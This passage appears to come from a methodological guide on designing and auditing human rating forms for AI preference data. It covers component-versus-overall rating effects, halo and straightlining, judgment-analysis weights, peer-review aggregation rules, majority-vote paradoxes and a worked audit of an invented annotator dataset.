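Schneider and colleagues ran seven such experiments. In the first three, people read about a visit to a fictional restaurant with excellent food and service but poor physical surroundings, then watched a short film as a distraction before rating the visit from 1 to 9 stars. In the next three, people rated a short film they had just watched, and in the last, students rated their own university. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a form with only an overall question or one that also listed components.

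The table lists the six experiments that included an overall-only form. The p-value is the probability of a difference in overall ratings at least as large as the one observed if the form had no effect.

| Experiment and form | People in experiment | Overall rating, asked alone | Overall rating on this form | Average component rating | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: restaurant, four components first | 166 | 6.23 | 6.75 | 7.17 | < .001 |
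| 1b: restaurant, four components first | 826 | 6.33 | 6.60 | 6.85 | .011 |
| 1b: restaurant, four components last | 826 | 6.33 | 6.52 | 7.08 | .068 |
| 1b: restaurant, four components named but not rated | 826 | 6.33 | 6.51 | – | .087 |
| 1c: restaurant, five components first | 392 | 6.44 | 6.84 | 7.13 | .004 |
| 1c: restaurant, ten components first | 392 | 6.44 | 6.58 | 6.64 | .305 |
| 2a: film *Canhead*, four components first | 192 | 5.87 | 6.02 | 6.68 | .558 |
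| 2b: film *Xiao Xiao*, four components first | 198 | 5.72 | 4.69 | 5.05 | < .001 |
| 3: own university, six components first | 142 | 6.15 | 6.87 | 6.65 | .006 |

When the form included components, the overall rating always differed from the overall-only rating in the direction of the component average, whether up or down. *Xiao Xiao*, a crude martial arts animation, scored badly for story and visual effects, and people who had rated those first gave the film a full star less. Schneider and colleagues explain the pattern by accessibility, the same idea as in the 1991 study: rating a component brings it to mind, and the overall rating then relies on it more.

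The result for *Canhead* was not significant. In two other experiments, the overall rating went past the component average, which a simple pull towards that average can't explain. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people gave some components more weight than others, or that rating weak components brought other bad memories to mind. The experiments did not test the mental process directly.

The remaining experiment, 2c, is the most worrying for anyone who writes rating forms. All 847 people watched *Xiao Xiao* and rated three components before the film as a whole. The two groups' forms differed in one question. One group rated the quality of the video stream, which people rated highly, and the other rated the story, which people disliked. The first group gave the film 5.70 stars and the second 4.95, so replacing the story question with one about the video stream raised the overall rating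 by three-quarters of a star.

### What the list of components does to a choice

The pull of overall scores towards component scores can change how answers compare, because it depends on how each answer scores on the qualities the form happens to list. A form that raised every answer's overall score by the same amount would leave those comparisons unchanged.

In the restaurant experiments where the effect was significant, the overall rating moved a little over halfway towards the component average. Suppose the overall ratings of the leap-year answers move exactly halfway. Without component questions, the rater would give A an overall rating of 4 and B an overall rating of 3.

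| Components rated first | Overall score for A | Overall score for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Correctness and completeness | 4.25 | 3.00 | 1.25 |
| Correctness, clarity and completeness | 4.00 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Clarity and completeness | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |

If the form leaves out correctness, the same rater judging the same answers can no longer separate a right answer from a wrong one. A project could run into this problem if it has specialists rate correctness and asks everyone else to rate style and give an overall verdict.

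Schneider and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which of their ratings was biased. The group that gave only an overall rating may have forgotten how good the food was. Developers can sometimes tell, because experts can verify the errors in some AI answers. They can give both forms to similar annotators and see which form leads people to choose the correct answer more often. Rating correctness first may well do so if it makes people check the facts before they decide.

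A developer running the test would need roughly 310 people per form, each rating one item, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the 0.27 stars in experiment 1b. This estimate uses the standard deviation of individual ratings in that experiment, which was about 1.2.

### Does putting the verdict first protect it?

Asking for the overall rating before the component ratings may not stop the components from affecting it. Schneider and colleagues expected this order to remove the effect, but in experiment 1b the overall rating was 6.52 when the components came last and 6.33 when there were no components. They suspect that some people went back and changed their overall rating after scoring the components.

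The overall ratings in the two orders, 6.52 and 6.60, are too close to show that the effect depends on order, although people often read the result for components first (p = .011) as a real effect and the result for components last (p = .068) as no effect. The difference of 0.08 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.12 based on the published figures. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether asking for the overall rating first helps when people can revise it. A form that locks the overall rating before showing the components would prevent such revisions, but people who have rated many answers will still know which components are coming.

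Asking for the verdict first seems to have had a clearer effect on the components. Atmosphere, the restaurant's weak point, averaged 2.98 stars when people rated it before the overall question and 3.61 when they rated it after, a gap of about 3.6 standard errors. Food and service scored almost the same in both orders. The likely explanation is a halo effect, in which people who had just given the restaurant 6 or 7 stars became reluctant to give any part of it a 3. If the same happens with AI answers, asking for the verdict first would hide the one serious flaw in an otherwise good answer, which is often what the developer most needs to know.

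Asking about components first can bias the overall judgment in a way that is harder to see, because people like to appear consistent. Schneider and colleagues cite a survey by Hyman and Sheatsley (1950) on whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries. When that question came first, 36.5% said yes. When it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters, 73.1% did. An annotator who has just scored A higher on every component may feel a similar pressure to choose A overall, even if they prefer B. The data will then contain fewer dominance violations, but this is weak evidence that the components cover what people care about.

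### A rival explanation from TripAdvisor

Chen, Hong and Liu (2018), in *The Value of Multidimensional Rating Systems*, argue that component ratings affect overall ratings for a different reason. In January 2009, the travel site TripAdvisor began letting people rate several aspects of a restaurant as well as give an overall score. Chen, Hong and Liu compared how ratings of the same restaurants changed on TripAdvisor and on Yelp, which had only an overall score. Ratings under the single-score system drifted down, while those under the new system were significantly higher and less spread out.

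Chen, Hong and Liu attribute the rise in scores to better information. For example, someone who wants a quiet dinner can use the atmosphere ratings to pick a suitable restaurant and enjoy it more. In two randomised experiments, component ratings helped people find products that fitted their preferences and made them more confident in their choices. Chen, Hong and Liu also tested whether the form itself could have primed people to give higher scores, and rejected that explanation.

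Schneider and colleagues think that test was too weak. Its participants read four reviews of two or three sentences each, then rated the restaurant on one of the two forms. The ratings differed, but not significantly. Such short reviews gave people little to judge the components by. Better information cannot explain Schneider and colleagues' own results, because their participants saw no earlier ratings and did not choose what to rate. It also does not predict the fall for *Xiao Xiao*.

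The two explanations are compatible because one concerns people who read ratings before choosing and the other concerns people who give ratings. Annotators normally rate whatever the project assigns, so better information can't lead them to answers they will like more. For a preference dataset, then, only the form's effect on the rater matters, unless annotators can see each other's scores.

### How many components to list

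A balanced list of components probably matters more than a long one, although a longer list is more likely to be balanced. In the restaurant experiment, asking about components shifted the overall rating by 0.40 stars when there were five components and by 0.14 when there were ten. The extra five included noise level, which scored 3.56, and years in business, which scored 5.75. They brought the component average down to 6.64, close to the 6.44 that people gave when asked only for an overall rating. The researchers say this is why the overall rating shifted so little. Ten components with high scores would presumably have raised it more.

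A longer list may also help by letting people record a complaint about one attribute separately. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How does the number of attribute ratings affect a product's overall rating?*, studied hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and ran a randomised experiment. People who rated more attributes gave higher and less extreme overall ratings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rating several attributes makes people less inclined to let their opinion of one attribute affect the overall score. For example, a guest who can give the breakfast one star may not mark down the whole hotel. The TripAdvisor reviewers chose how many attributes to rate, so their results could reflect differences between reviewers, but the experiment does not have this problem.

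Asking annotators to rate a component such as tone can be useful even if nobody plans to train on it. Without that question, an annotator who dislikes an AI answer's condescending tone may give the answer a lower correctness score instead. An "anything else?" box is a simpler alternative, though tired annotators will often leave it empty.

Some projects could drop the overall question. IESE Insight's *Starry right?*, a summary by Schneider's business school of work by Schneider and colleagues, suggests that review platforms calculate the overall score from the components instead of asking for both. This prevents the two kinds of rating from influencing each other. But the developer then has to choose the weights, and the score omits any quality people care about that the form doesn't list.

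### Grids and the order of components

Rating forms often show the components as a grid, with one row for each and the same scale across the top. The quickest way to fill in a grid is to click straight down one column, which survey researchers call straightlining. In 2004, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad found that people answered related questions faster, and their answers correlated more strongly, when the questions shared one grid than when each had its own screen. On an AI feedback form, the extra correlation would look like a halo effect, even if the annotator had formed no impression of the answer.

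Identical scores on every scale may be honest, so it helps to include a scale on which a higher score doesn't mean a better answer, such as the succinct-to-verbose scale in HelpSteer3-Preference. Someone who gives 5 for correctness, clarity and verbosity to many answers in a row, including short ones, is probably not reading the labels. Showing the questions on separate screens makes straightlining less convenient, but it takes longer, and annotators paid by the task may resent the extra clicks.

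In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, Kim tested whether the order of the criteria changes the halo effect in scores for second-language essays. Eleven newly trained raters scored 30 essays on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, with the criteria in standard, reverse and random order. The group's overall halo effect was about the same in the standard and reverse orders, and smaller in the random order.

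Kim measured halo with a statistical model that estimates each writer's ability, each rater's severity and how hard it is to score well on each criterion. If the criteria turn out to be almost equally hard, the raters as a group may not be distinguishing between them. This indirect measure could improve even if no individual rater distinguishes the criteria any better. For example, if the first criterion always gets the harshest scores, a fixed order will distort the estimated difficulties, while a random order will spread the distortion evenly across the criteria. The study had only eleven raters, so it justifies trying random order but is weak evidence that it works.

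Order could matter because a criterion's position may affect how much attention it gets. In an eye-tracking study that Kim describes, Winke and Lim (2015) found that raters looked longest at the criterion in the left-most column of the scoring sheet and least at the one on the far right. Order may also have affected ratings in the restaurant experiments. Atmosphere averaged 3.79 stars in experiment 1a, which used TripAdvisor's fixed order, but only 2.98 in 1b, which used a random order. The participants were different, though, so something else might explain the gap. Randomizing the order is easy in software, but if the order keeps changing, annotators who expect correctness in the top row will sometimes score the wrong quality. Giving each annotator a different order and then keeping it fixed avoids most of those mistakes.

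### Training, separate raters and delayed verdicts

Training raters is the standard remedy in essay scoring. Kim reports wide agreement that it reduces bias among new raters, but Weigle found in 1994 that it had less effect on experienced ones. Eckes found that how harshly experienced raters scored a criterion depended on how important they thought it was. A project that hires teachers or lawyers for their expertise may therefore find them the hardest to retrain. Worked examples can still show raters how to score overlapping components, such as whether a missing exception counts against correctness, completeness or both.

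A developer can also have different people give the overall and component judgments, so that one person's overall verdict can't influence another's correctness score. This doesn't remove the halo effect entirely, because someone who only rates correctness still sees the tidy list in answer B and may like it. The developer also can no longer find dominance violations within one person's ratings. Having the same person return to the answer on another day keeps that check possible, but the second session has to be scheduled and the person will forget some things in between. With AI raters, the equivalent is a separate call for each criterion.

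In 2019, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol, a procedure for business decisions that keeps one decision-maker but delays the overall judgment. The people responsible first agree on a short list of factors that matter to the decision. They then assess each factor on the facts, with as little reference to the others as possible. They form an overall judgment only after they have completed all the assessments and looked at them together, and they may use intuition rather than a formula.

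The protocol grew out of army interviews that Kahneman redesigned in Israel in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit. He had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving on to the next. By his account, the new scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old impressions had, and an intuitive overall score given at the end did as well as the sum of the six. The redesign changed the questions as well as the timing of the overall judgment, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the delay.

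In annotation, the protocol means scoring the components before the overall judgment, with two safeguards that ordinary forms often lack. Someone considers whether the list of components covers what matters, which limits the damage from a lopsided list. Raters also base each score on evidence, for example by checking an answer's claims before scoring its correctness. However, a rater can still like an answer on sight, and the checking makes each judgment slower and more expensive. The protocol makes most sense for answers where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as medical advice.

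No single form protects both overall and component judgments. If a project needs only overall choices, it is safest to ask for those alone, or to lock them before any component question appears. If it needs trustworthy correctness scores, annotators should give them before making the overall choice, or a different person should provide them. A project that needs both can randomly assign half its annotators to each order and measure how much the answers differ.

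| Choice on the form | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Components first, verdict last | A written verdict that colours the component scores, and snap verdicts | The listed components pull the verdict, and raters may make it match their scores |
| Verdict first, then locked | Listed components that pull the verdict | More halo in the component scores, and no chance to correct a hasty verdict |
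| Different people for verdict and components | Influence of one written judgment on the other | More raters, and no way to check one person's consistency |
| Components only, with a calculated overall score | Influence in either direction between the two | The developer must choose the weights and loses unlisted qualities |
| A longer, balanced list of components | A verdict tilted by a few flattering or damning questions | Time, fatigue and more straightlining |
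| A box for other qualities | Complaints that end up in the wrong score | Reading time, and many empty boxes |
| One component per screen | Straightlining | Slower work |
| Component order that varies between raters | Extra attention to the same component every time | Some slips, and slightly harder training |
| Definitions and worked examples | Confusion between similar components | Preparation time, with less effect on experienced raters |
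| "Including the qualities you have just rated" in the overall question | Raters who leave those qualities out of the verdict | A few more words, and possibly more pressure to match the scores |

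## Checking how components are combined into a verdict

When a form collects both overall and component judgments, a developer can infer the rule a rater seems to use to combine the components. The usual guess is a weighted sum, but there are other possibilities. The table shows four kinds of rule applied to the leap-year answers. Answer A scored 5 for correctness, 3 for clarity and 4 for completeness, and answer B scored 2, 5 and 4.

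| Rule | How it works | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. | Clarity counts for 60%, the others for 20% each. | B wins, 4.2 to 3.6 |
| Veto | One bad enough score fails the answer, whatever else it does. | Correctness below 3 fails. | B fails |
| Threshold | Each component has to reach a minimum, and anything above it makes no difference. | Every component needs at least a 2. | Both pass |
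| Lexical priority | The most important component decides, and the next one only breaks ties. | Clarity first, then correctness. | B wins |

Vetoes are most common for safety, since few people think good prose makes up for dangerous advice. Raters can also mix rules, for example by failing unsafe answers and using a weighted sum for the rest. The HelpSteer3 guidelines give raters an ordered list of what to consider, which is close to lexical priority.

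### When to call a rater incoherent

All four rules are monotone, so raising a component score never lowers the verdict. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, assume only this about how scientists judge papers, and it is a sensible standard for annotators too. A developer can compare every pair of answers that one rater scored and look for dominance violations, in which one answer scores at least as high as the other on every component but gets a lower verdict. This includes pairs with identical component scores and different verdicts. If there are no violations, at least one monotone rule fits all of that rater's verdicts exactly.

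The test is weak when the form has many components, because one answer rarely beats the other on all of them. If the components are unrelated and there are no ties, this happens in 25% of pairs with three components, 6% with five and less than 1% with eight. Finding no inconsistencies on an eight-component form is therefore very weak evidence that overall judgments are consistent with component judgments.

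A single small violation is weak evidence that a rater is incoherent. Two answers can both get a 4 for correctness when the rater thinks one is slightly better, and that hidden difference may decide the verdict. It is safer to call a rater incoherent only when violations are large or repeated, or when the rater gives different verdicts on seeing the same answers again, and not just because the verdicts fit a weighted sum poorly.

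### How a consistent veto looks inconsistent

Suppose a rater scores ten answers. Five are safe and five unsafe, and each group has one answer at every level of correctness from 1 to 5. The rater's rule is simple: an unsafe answer gets a 1 overall, and a safe answer gets its correctness score. The best-fitting linear regression, with safe coded as 1 and unsafe as 0, is

predicted O = −0.5 + 0.5 × correctness + 2 × safe

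| Correctness | Safe: actual verdict | Safe: predicted | Unsafe: actual verdict | Unsafe: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The squared prediction errors add up to 5, and the squared differences between the verdicts and their mean add up to 20. The regression therefore explains only 75% of the variation in the verdicts (R² = 0.75), although the rater followed the rule perfectly. It also predicts the same verdict, 2, for a safe but completely wrong answer and an unsafe but completely right one.

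The standard reading in judgment analysis, the branch of psychology that models people's verdicts in this way, is that R² measures how consistently a judge uses the available information and 1 − R² measures inconsistency (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021). On that reading, a quarter of this rater's variation is inconsistency.

Letting the effect of correctness depend on safety fixes the problem. The formula O = 1 + safe × (correctness − 1) fits all ten verdicts exactly. A developer who doesn't know which veto to look for can show the rater some of the answers again, since a rater with a strict veto will repeat the same verdicts and an erratic one won't. If all the answers in a batch are safe, safety cannot explain any differences between verdicts, so its absence from the fitted rule doesn't show how the rater would judge a dangerous answer.

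Some experts use rules in which one factor changes the importance of another. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors, and found that both used such rules to a substantial degree.

### The weights people state and the weights they use

In judgment analysis, a researcher collects one person's verdicts on many cases, regresses them on the pieces of information in each case, called cues, and treats the coefficients as the weights that the verdicts imply. The method is older than its name and has changed little since 1923, when Henry Wallace proposed using linear models to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. For annotation data, the cues are the component scores, and the regression can be one step in an audit.

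Researchers often ask people for their own weights too, for example by having them divide 100 points among the cues. These stated weights tend to differ from the regression weights. In *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, Beckstead (2007) cites a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein and two later reviews for the widely accepted finding that people have poor insight into their own rules. People also report using more cues than the regressions reveal.

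Some of that gap arises because many researchers count a cue as used only if its weight is statistically significant, which depends heavily on how many cases the person judged. Beckstead's best example is a 1978 study in which seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of pigs. They appeared to use 10.1 of 11 cues on average when they judged 128 written descriptions, but only 0.9 when they made 16 judgments from photographs. Many of the cues were more strongly related to the verdicts in the photograph version, but there were too few judgments for them to reach significance.

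The same thing could easily happen with annotators. In another of Beckstead's examples, with six cues and 30 cases, one cue had a weight of 0.267 and a standard error of 0.146. The weight isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.57, so the cue could matter a lot. A developer who told an annotator with a similar result for clarity "you are ignoring clarity" would be going well beyond the data.

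People also do better when they only have to recognise their own rule. In two studies by Reilly and Doherty, student judges tried to pick out their own set of weights from those implied by several people's verdicts. Seven of 11 succeeded in one study and 35 of 77 in the other. Beckstead warns that the researchers had replaced non-significant weights with zeros, and most of the students used the pattern of zeros as a clue. Even so, some people probably know their priorities better than they can express them in numbers.

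Halo makes implied weights harder to estimate because it makes the component scores rise and fall together. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends reporting the raw weight, which is the expected change in the verdict for each extra point on a component, because it doesn't depend on how strongly the components are correlated. Correlation still makes the estimate less precise, so if two components correlate at 0.8, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many answers to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated components. If the verdict also influenced the component scores, as in the completeness example earlier, more data won't remove the bias.

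### Can a formula do better than the judge?

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) made the best-known case for trusting people's component scores over their verdicts. It compared experts' and students' predictions with those of simple formulas that used the same information. The figures are correlations between the predictions and what actually happened, or the true value. The models of the judges used weights estimated from the judges' own predictions, and the random weights had the correct signs but were otherwise random.

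| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

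A linear model of a judge predicted better than the judge in every row. The usual explanation was that the model kept the judge's policy and dropped the day-to-day variation. But random weights predicted about as well as the model's, and equal weights predicted better, so the judges' particular weights can't have added much accuracy. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and scoring it, but bad at combining the scores.

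A weighted sum can predict verdicts very well even if the rater combines the components differently, so a good fit doesn't establish which rule the rater used. In the experiment with ellipses, the experimenters calculated the true values by multiplying the dimensions in pairs and adding the products, yet a plain sum of the dimensions still correlated 0.97 with those values.

Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights barely alter the ranking of a large group. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.80, and more if X and Y are positively related. But in a preference dataset, the pairs that matter most are often like A and B, where each answer is better at something, so the weights decide the winner. No single component can rule an answer out under an equal-weight formula either, so a dangerous answer can make up for the danger by being clear and complete.

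A serious defence of the overall verdict is that a person can use information that isn't on the list. Dawes's claim covers only comparisons in which the judge and the formula have "the same codable input variables". An annotator who has read the whole answer can also consider its tone, which a formula based on only three scores can't do.

Access to more information doesn't guarantee that people use it well. Dawes describes a 1972 study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the biopsies' features, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Although the doctors could see the whole biopsy, their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, while a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors because they were rating severity,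 whereas the regression was fitted to the survival data.

Developers can test the defence on their own data by checking whether annotators who judged the same answers agree on the part of each verdict that the component scores don't predict. If they do, the annotators are probably responding to something in the answers that the form or the formula left out. That could be tone, but it could also be length or a shared veto, so somebody has to read the answers to find out which. If they don't agree, that part is mostly noise or personal taste, and a calculated score loses little that a shared reward model could have learned.

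Many AI answers have no outcome comparable to survival, because the developer wants to know what people prefer and the verdict is the best evidence of that. Dawes's results are most relevant to questions with a checkable result, such as whether code runs or whether a medical claim is true.

### What peer review adds

Scientists who review papers and grant proposals, much like annotators, score a submission on several criteria and then recommend what to do with it. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, calls turning different qualities into one score "commensuration", and considers it biased when reviewers' weights, taken together, work against the goals of science. Perfectly consistent reviewers can therefore be biased in this sense, and so can annotators who all reward tidy formatting when the developer wants correct answers.

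Lee's main example for grants comes from a regression on 32,546 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One extra point for approach, which covers methods, was associated with a change of 6.7 points in the overall score, compared with 1.4 points for one extra point for innovation. Lee notes that 6.7 sounds odd on a scale from 1 to 9, so the contrast is more informative than the figures. The contrast may also understate the disadvantage to innovative proposals. Reviewers in another survey associated the most innovative projects with methodological risk, so these projects may also lose points for approach.

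Bias can also enter before the scores are combined. *NIH Peer Review* found that reviewers' criterion scores completely accounted for racial disparities in their overall scores, so checking only the aggregation rule would have found nothing wrong. The result also doesn't show that the criterion scores came before the overall judgment, because a general impression of an applicant could have influenced all of them.

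Reviewers can be told which rule to use, but they may not follow it. The AAAI 2013 conference on artificial intelligence had reviewers score papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria. To favour exciting but imperfect papers, it told them to give a strong accept to any paper with at least one 5 or 6 and no 1s. A paper with a 5 for clarity and a 2 for everything else would have qualified. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, many reviewers chose not to follow the instructions. I expect annotators would be just as reluctant to apply a rule that produces verdicts they think are absurd.

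Noothigattu and colleagues proposed learning the rule from the reviews instead. Their method searches all monotone rules for the one whose predictions are closest to the reviewers' recommendations, measured by the sum of the absolute differences:

total error = Σ |recommendation − f(criteria scores)|

"Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review" proves that, within a broad family of error measures for learning how criteria scores combine into an overall recommendation, only absolute error meets three conditions. If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the learned rule must give it too. A paper with a better set of recommendations must not rank below one with a worse set. And no reviewer should be able to pull the result towards their own opinion by exaggerating. Squared error fails the last condition. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, it produces 0.5, but the first reviewer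 can report 2 and get the 1 they wanted. Absolute error leads to a median, which exaggeration doesn't move in this way. The proof assumes that every reviewer judges every paper and that they all agree on the criteria scores, which is rarely the case in real annotation projects.

The team applied the method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference, with five criteria and recommendations from 1 to 10. The learned rule differed from a typical reviewer's recommendations by 0.47 points on average. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear effect. Writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad, a pattern that a weighted sum would not capture. The papers that the rule ranked highest had a 79.2% overlap with the accepted papers. Noothigattu and colleagues think their selection is better because it reflects the whole community's priorities,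 but they had no independent measure of quality to test this.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) fitted the same kind of rule to people's evaluations of reviews and used the average error, about 0.46, as a measure of subjectivity. That label is too narrow, because the error includes differences in priorities, random variation, and any quality that the criteria don't cover. A developer who replaces annotators' verdicts with a shared rule's predictions removes all three.

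### When majorities contradict each other

Majority votes can produce the same kind of group conflict as averages, even if every annotator applies the same rule. Suppose three annotators judge whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe, and each approves it only if it is both.

| | Correct? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 2 | No | Yes | No |
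| Annotator 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

When annotators vote on each question separately, the majority can find an answer correct and safe yet reject it, even though no annotator holds that combination of views. List and Pettit analysed this paradox in 2002 and credit its discovery to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who noticed it in courts with several judges. In their example, two of three judges find that a valid contract existed and two find that the defendant's behaviour breached it, but only one finds both. With three criteria, a majority can accept each criterion while everyone rejects the conclusion.

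A project can avoid the contradiction by taking a majority vote on each criterion and deriving the verdict from the results, or by taking a majority vote on the verdict and ignoring the criteria. To see why the choice matters, suppose each annotator judges each criterion correctly 70% of the time, independently of everything else.

| Answer | Derived from majorities on the criteria | Majority of overall verdicts |
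|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | Approved 61% of the time | Approved 49% of the time |
| Correct but unsafe | Approved 17% of the time | Approved 11% of the time |

Voting on the criteria accepts more good answers but also more dangerous ones. That tradeoff might be acceptable when collecting examples of helpful answers, though it probably isn't when screening medical advice. The two methods disagree on 13% of the good answers, and each disagreement is an instance of the paradox. Real datasets should contain fewer instances, because many answers are easy to judge and annotators agree on them.

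Datasets that publish a separate majority vote for each question can contain rows that seem to violate a veto rule even though every annotator followed it. A regression on those rows estimates a rule that no annotator used, so a developer has to run the regression on each annotator's labels before combining the labels.

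## Auditing a dataset step by step

An audit of overall and component judgments needs each annotator's ratings, not averages or majority votes. The calculations below use an invented dataset of 100 prompts with two answers each. Four annotators, Maya, Ines, Tom and Joan, each score all 200 answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and overall quality, and choose the better answer to each prompt. Two weeks later, each annotator scores 50 of the answers again.

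### Step 1: Keep each annotator's ratings separate

The most useful layout has one row for each time a person judged an answer.

| Annotator | Sitting | Prompt | Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Completeness | Overall | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 17 | A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Maya | 1 | 17 | B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Maya | 2 | 17 | B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Ines | 1 | 17 | A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes |

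Averaging ratings before correlating them changes what the correlation measures. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for example, averaged each participant's attribute ratings over all their conversations before correlating the attributes. This is a reasonable way to compare people, but it can't show whether someone who finds a particular answer fluent also rates it as more factual. Generous raters have high averages on every attribute and strict raters have low ones, so the averages can correlate even if no individual's ratings do.

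### Step 2: Tabulate the correlations

Calculate the correlations for one annotator at a time. These are Maya's, from her first sitting:

| | Clarity | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Clarity | | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Completeness | | | 0.59 |

The correlation between correctness and clarity is 0.60 for Maya, 0.58 for Ines, 0.88 for Tom and 0.35 for Joan. The average of 0.60 hides how far Tom and Joan are from the other two. Tom gave all three components the same score on 170 of the 200 answers, so he may be repeating one score without judging each component separately.

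Joan gave 180 answers a 5 for clarity, so her scores can't show differences in clarity among them. Because of this ceiling effect, her correlation depends heavily on how she scored the other 20, and its low value is weak evidence that she separates the two qualities. A histogram of each annotator's scores makes this effect easy to spot.

Pooling easy and hard prompts can make unrelated ratings appear correlated. Suppose answers to easy prompts average 1.5 points higher than answers to hard prompts on both correctness and clarity. Within each group, the two ratings are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 0.75. If half the prompts are easy, the pooled correlation is 0.50. An auditor can remove this effect by taking the difference between the two answers to each prompt on each component, then correlating the differences. Maya's correlation falls only from 0.60 to 0.57, so prompt difficulty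 explains little of it.

### Step 3: Estimate reliability and correct for it

The correlation between Maya's two sittings estimates the reliability of her ratings. It is 0.70 for correctness and 0.80 for clarity. Random error weakens correlations, and turning the attenuation formula around gives an estimate of what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first rating × reliability of the second)

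= 0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.80) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

The corrected correlation is imprecise. With 50 repeated answers, the 95% confidence intervals for the two reliabilities run from about 0.52 to 0.82 and from about 0.67 to 0.88. The corrected correlation is 0.71 if both reliabilities are at the top of their intervals and 1.02 if both are at the bottom, though a real correlation cannot exceed 1. In a simulation based on psychological laboratory tasks, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* found corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72 when the true correlation was 0.80.

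A narrow range of quality can make a careful annotator look unreliable. In Maya's correctness scores, 70% of the variation is stable and 30% is random error. If the next batch comes from a single strong model, the answers may differ less, and the stable variation might halve while the error stays the same. Her reliability would then fall from 0.70 to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30), or 0.54, even though she rates as carefully as before.

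It also matters which answers are repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting from the chatbot. Few people have a settled opinion of a greeting, so a retest of greetings would be weak evidence of how reliably someone rates medical advice.

Reliability also depends on why people are rating. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* estimated the agreement between supervisors' overall ratings at 0.61 for research ratings and 0.45 for administrative ones. Mixing repeated answers into ordinary work is therefore better than testing annotators in a special session. The gap between the first and repeat ratings should be long enough for annotators to forget their first scores.

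### Why the correction fails when errors are shared

The correction assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same person gives both within a minute. If Maya is in a good mood, or likes an answer's opening joke, she may score both its correctness and its clarity too high. This shared error raises the correlation, and the formula then raises it further.

Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, analyse the same problem in laboratory data, where a mistake in preparing one sample can shift every substance measured in it. If both ratings have the same amounts of each kind of error, their formula becomes

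observed correlation = (true correlation + s) / (1 + u + s)

Here s is the variance of the shared error and u is the variance of each rating's separate error, both divided by the variance of the true quality. If the true correlation is 0.50, s is 0.4 and u is 0.1, the observed correlation is (0.50 + 0.4) / (1 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.60, which is too high.

If the shared error changes between sittings, as a mood would, each rating has a reliability of 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. The usual correction then raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.90, even further from the true value of 0.50. If the shared error lasts, because Maya still likes the joke two weeks later, it adds to the measured reliability, which rises to 1.4 / 1.5, or 0.93. The corrected correlation is then 0.64. Neither correction recovers the true value, because a retest cannot separate the answer's actual qualities from Maya's lasting opinion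 of it.

A better approach is to compare one annotator's correctness ratings with another's clarity ratings. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of yeast genes, used correlations between repeated measurements in a similar way, assuming that the errors in different measurements were unrelated. Ratings from two annotators come closer to meeting that assumption than two ratings from the same annotator. The matching reliabilities are now the correlations between Maya's and Ines's ratings of the same component, which are 0.50 for correctness and 0.60 for clarity.

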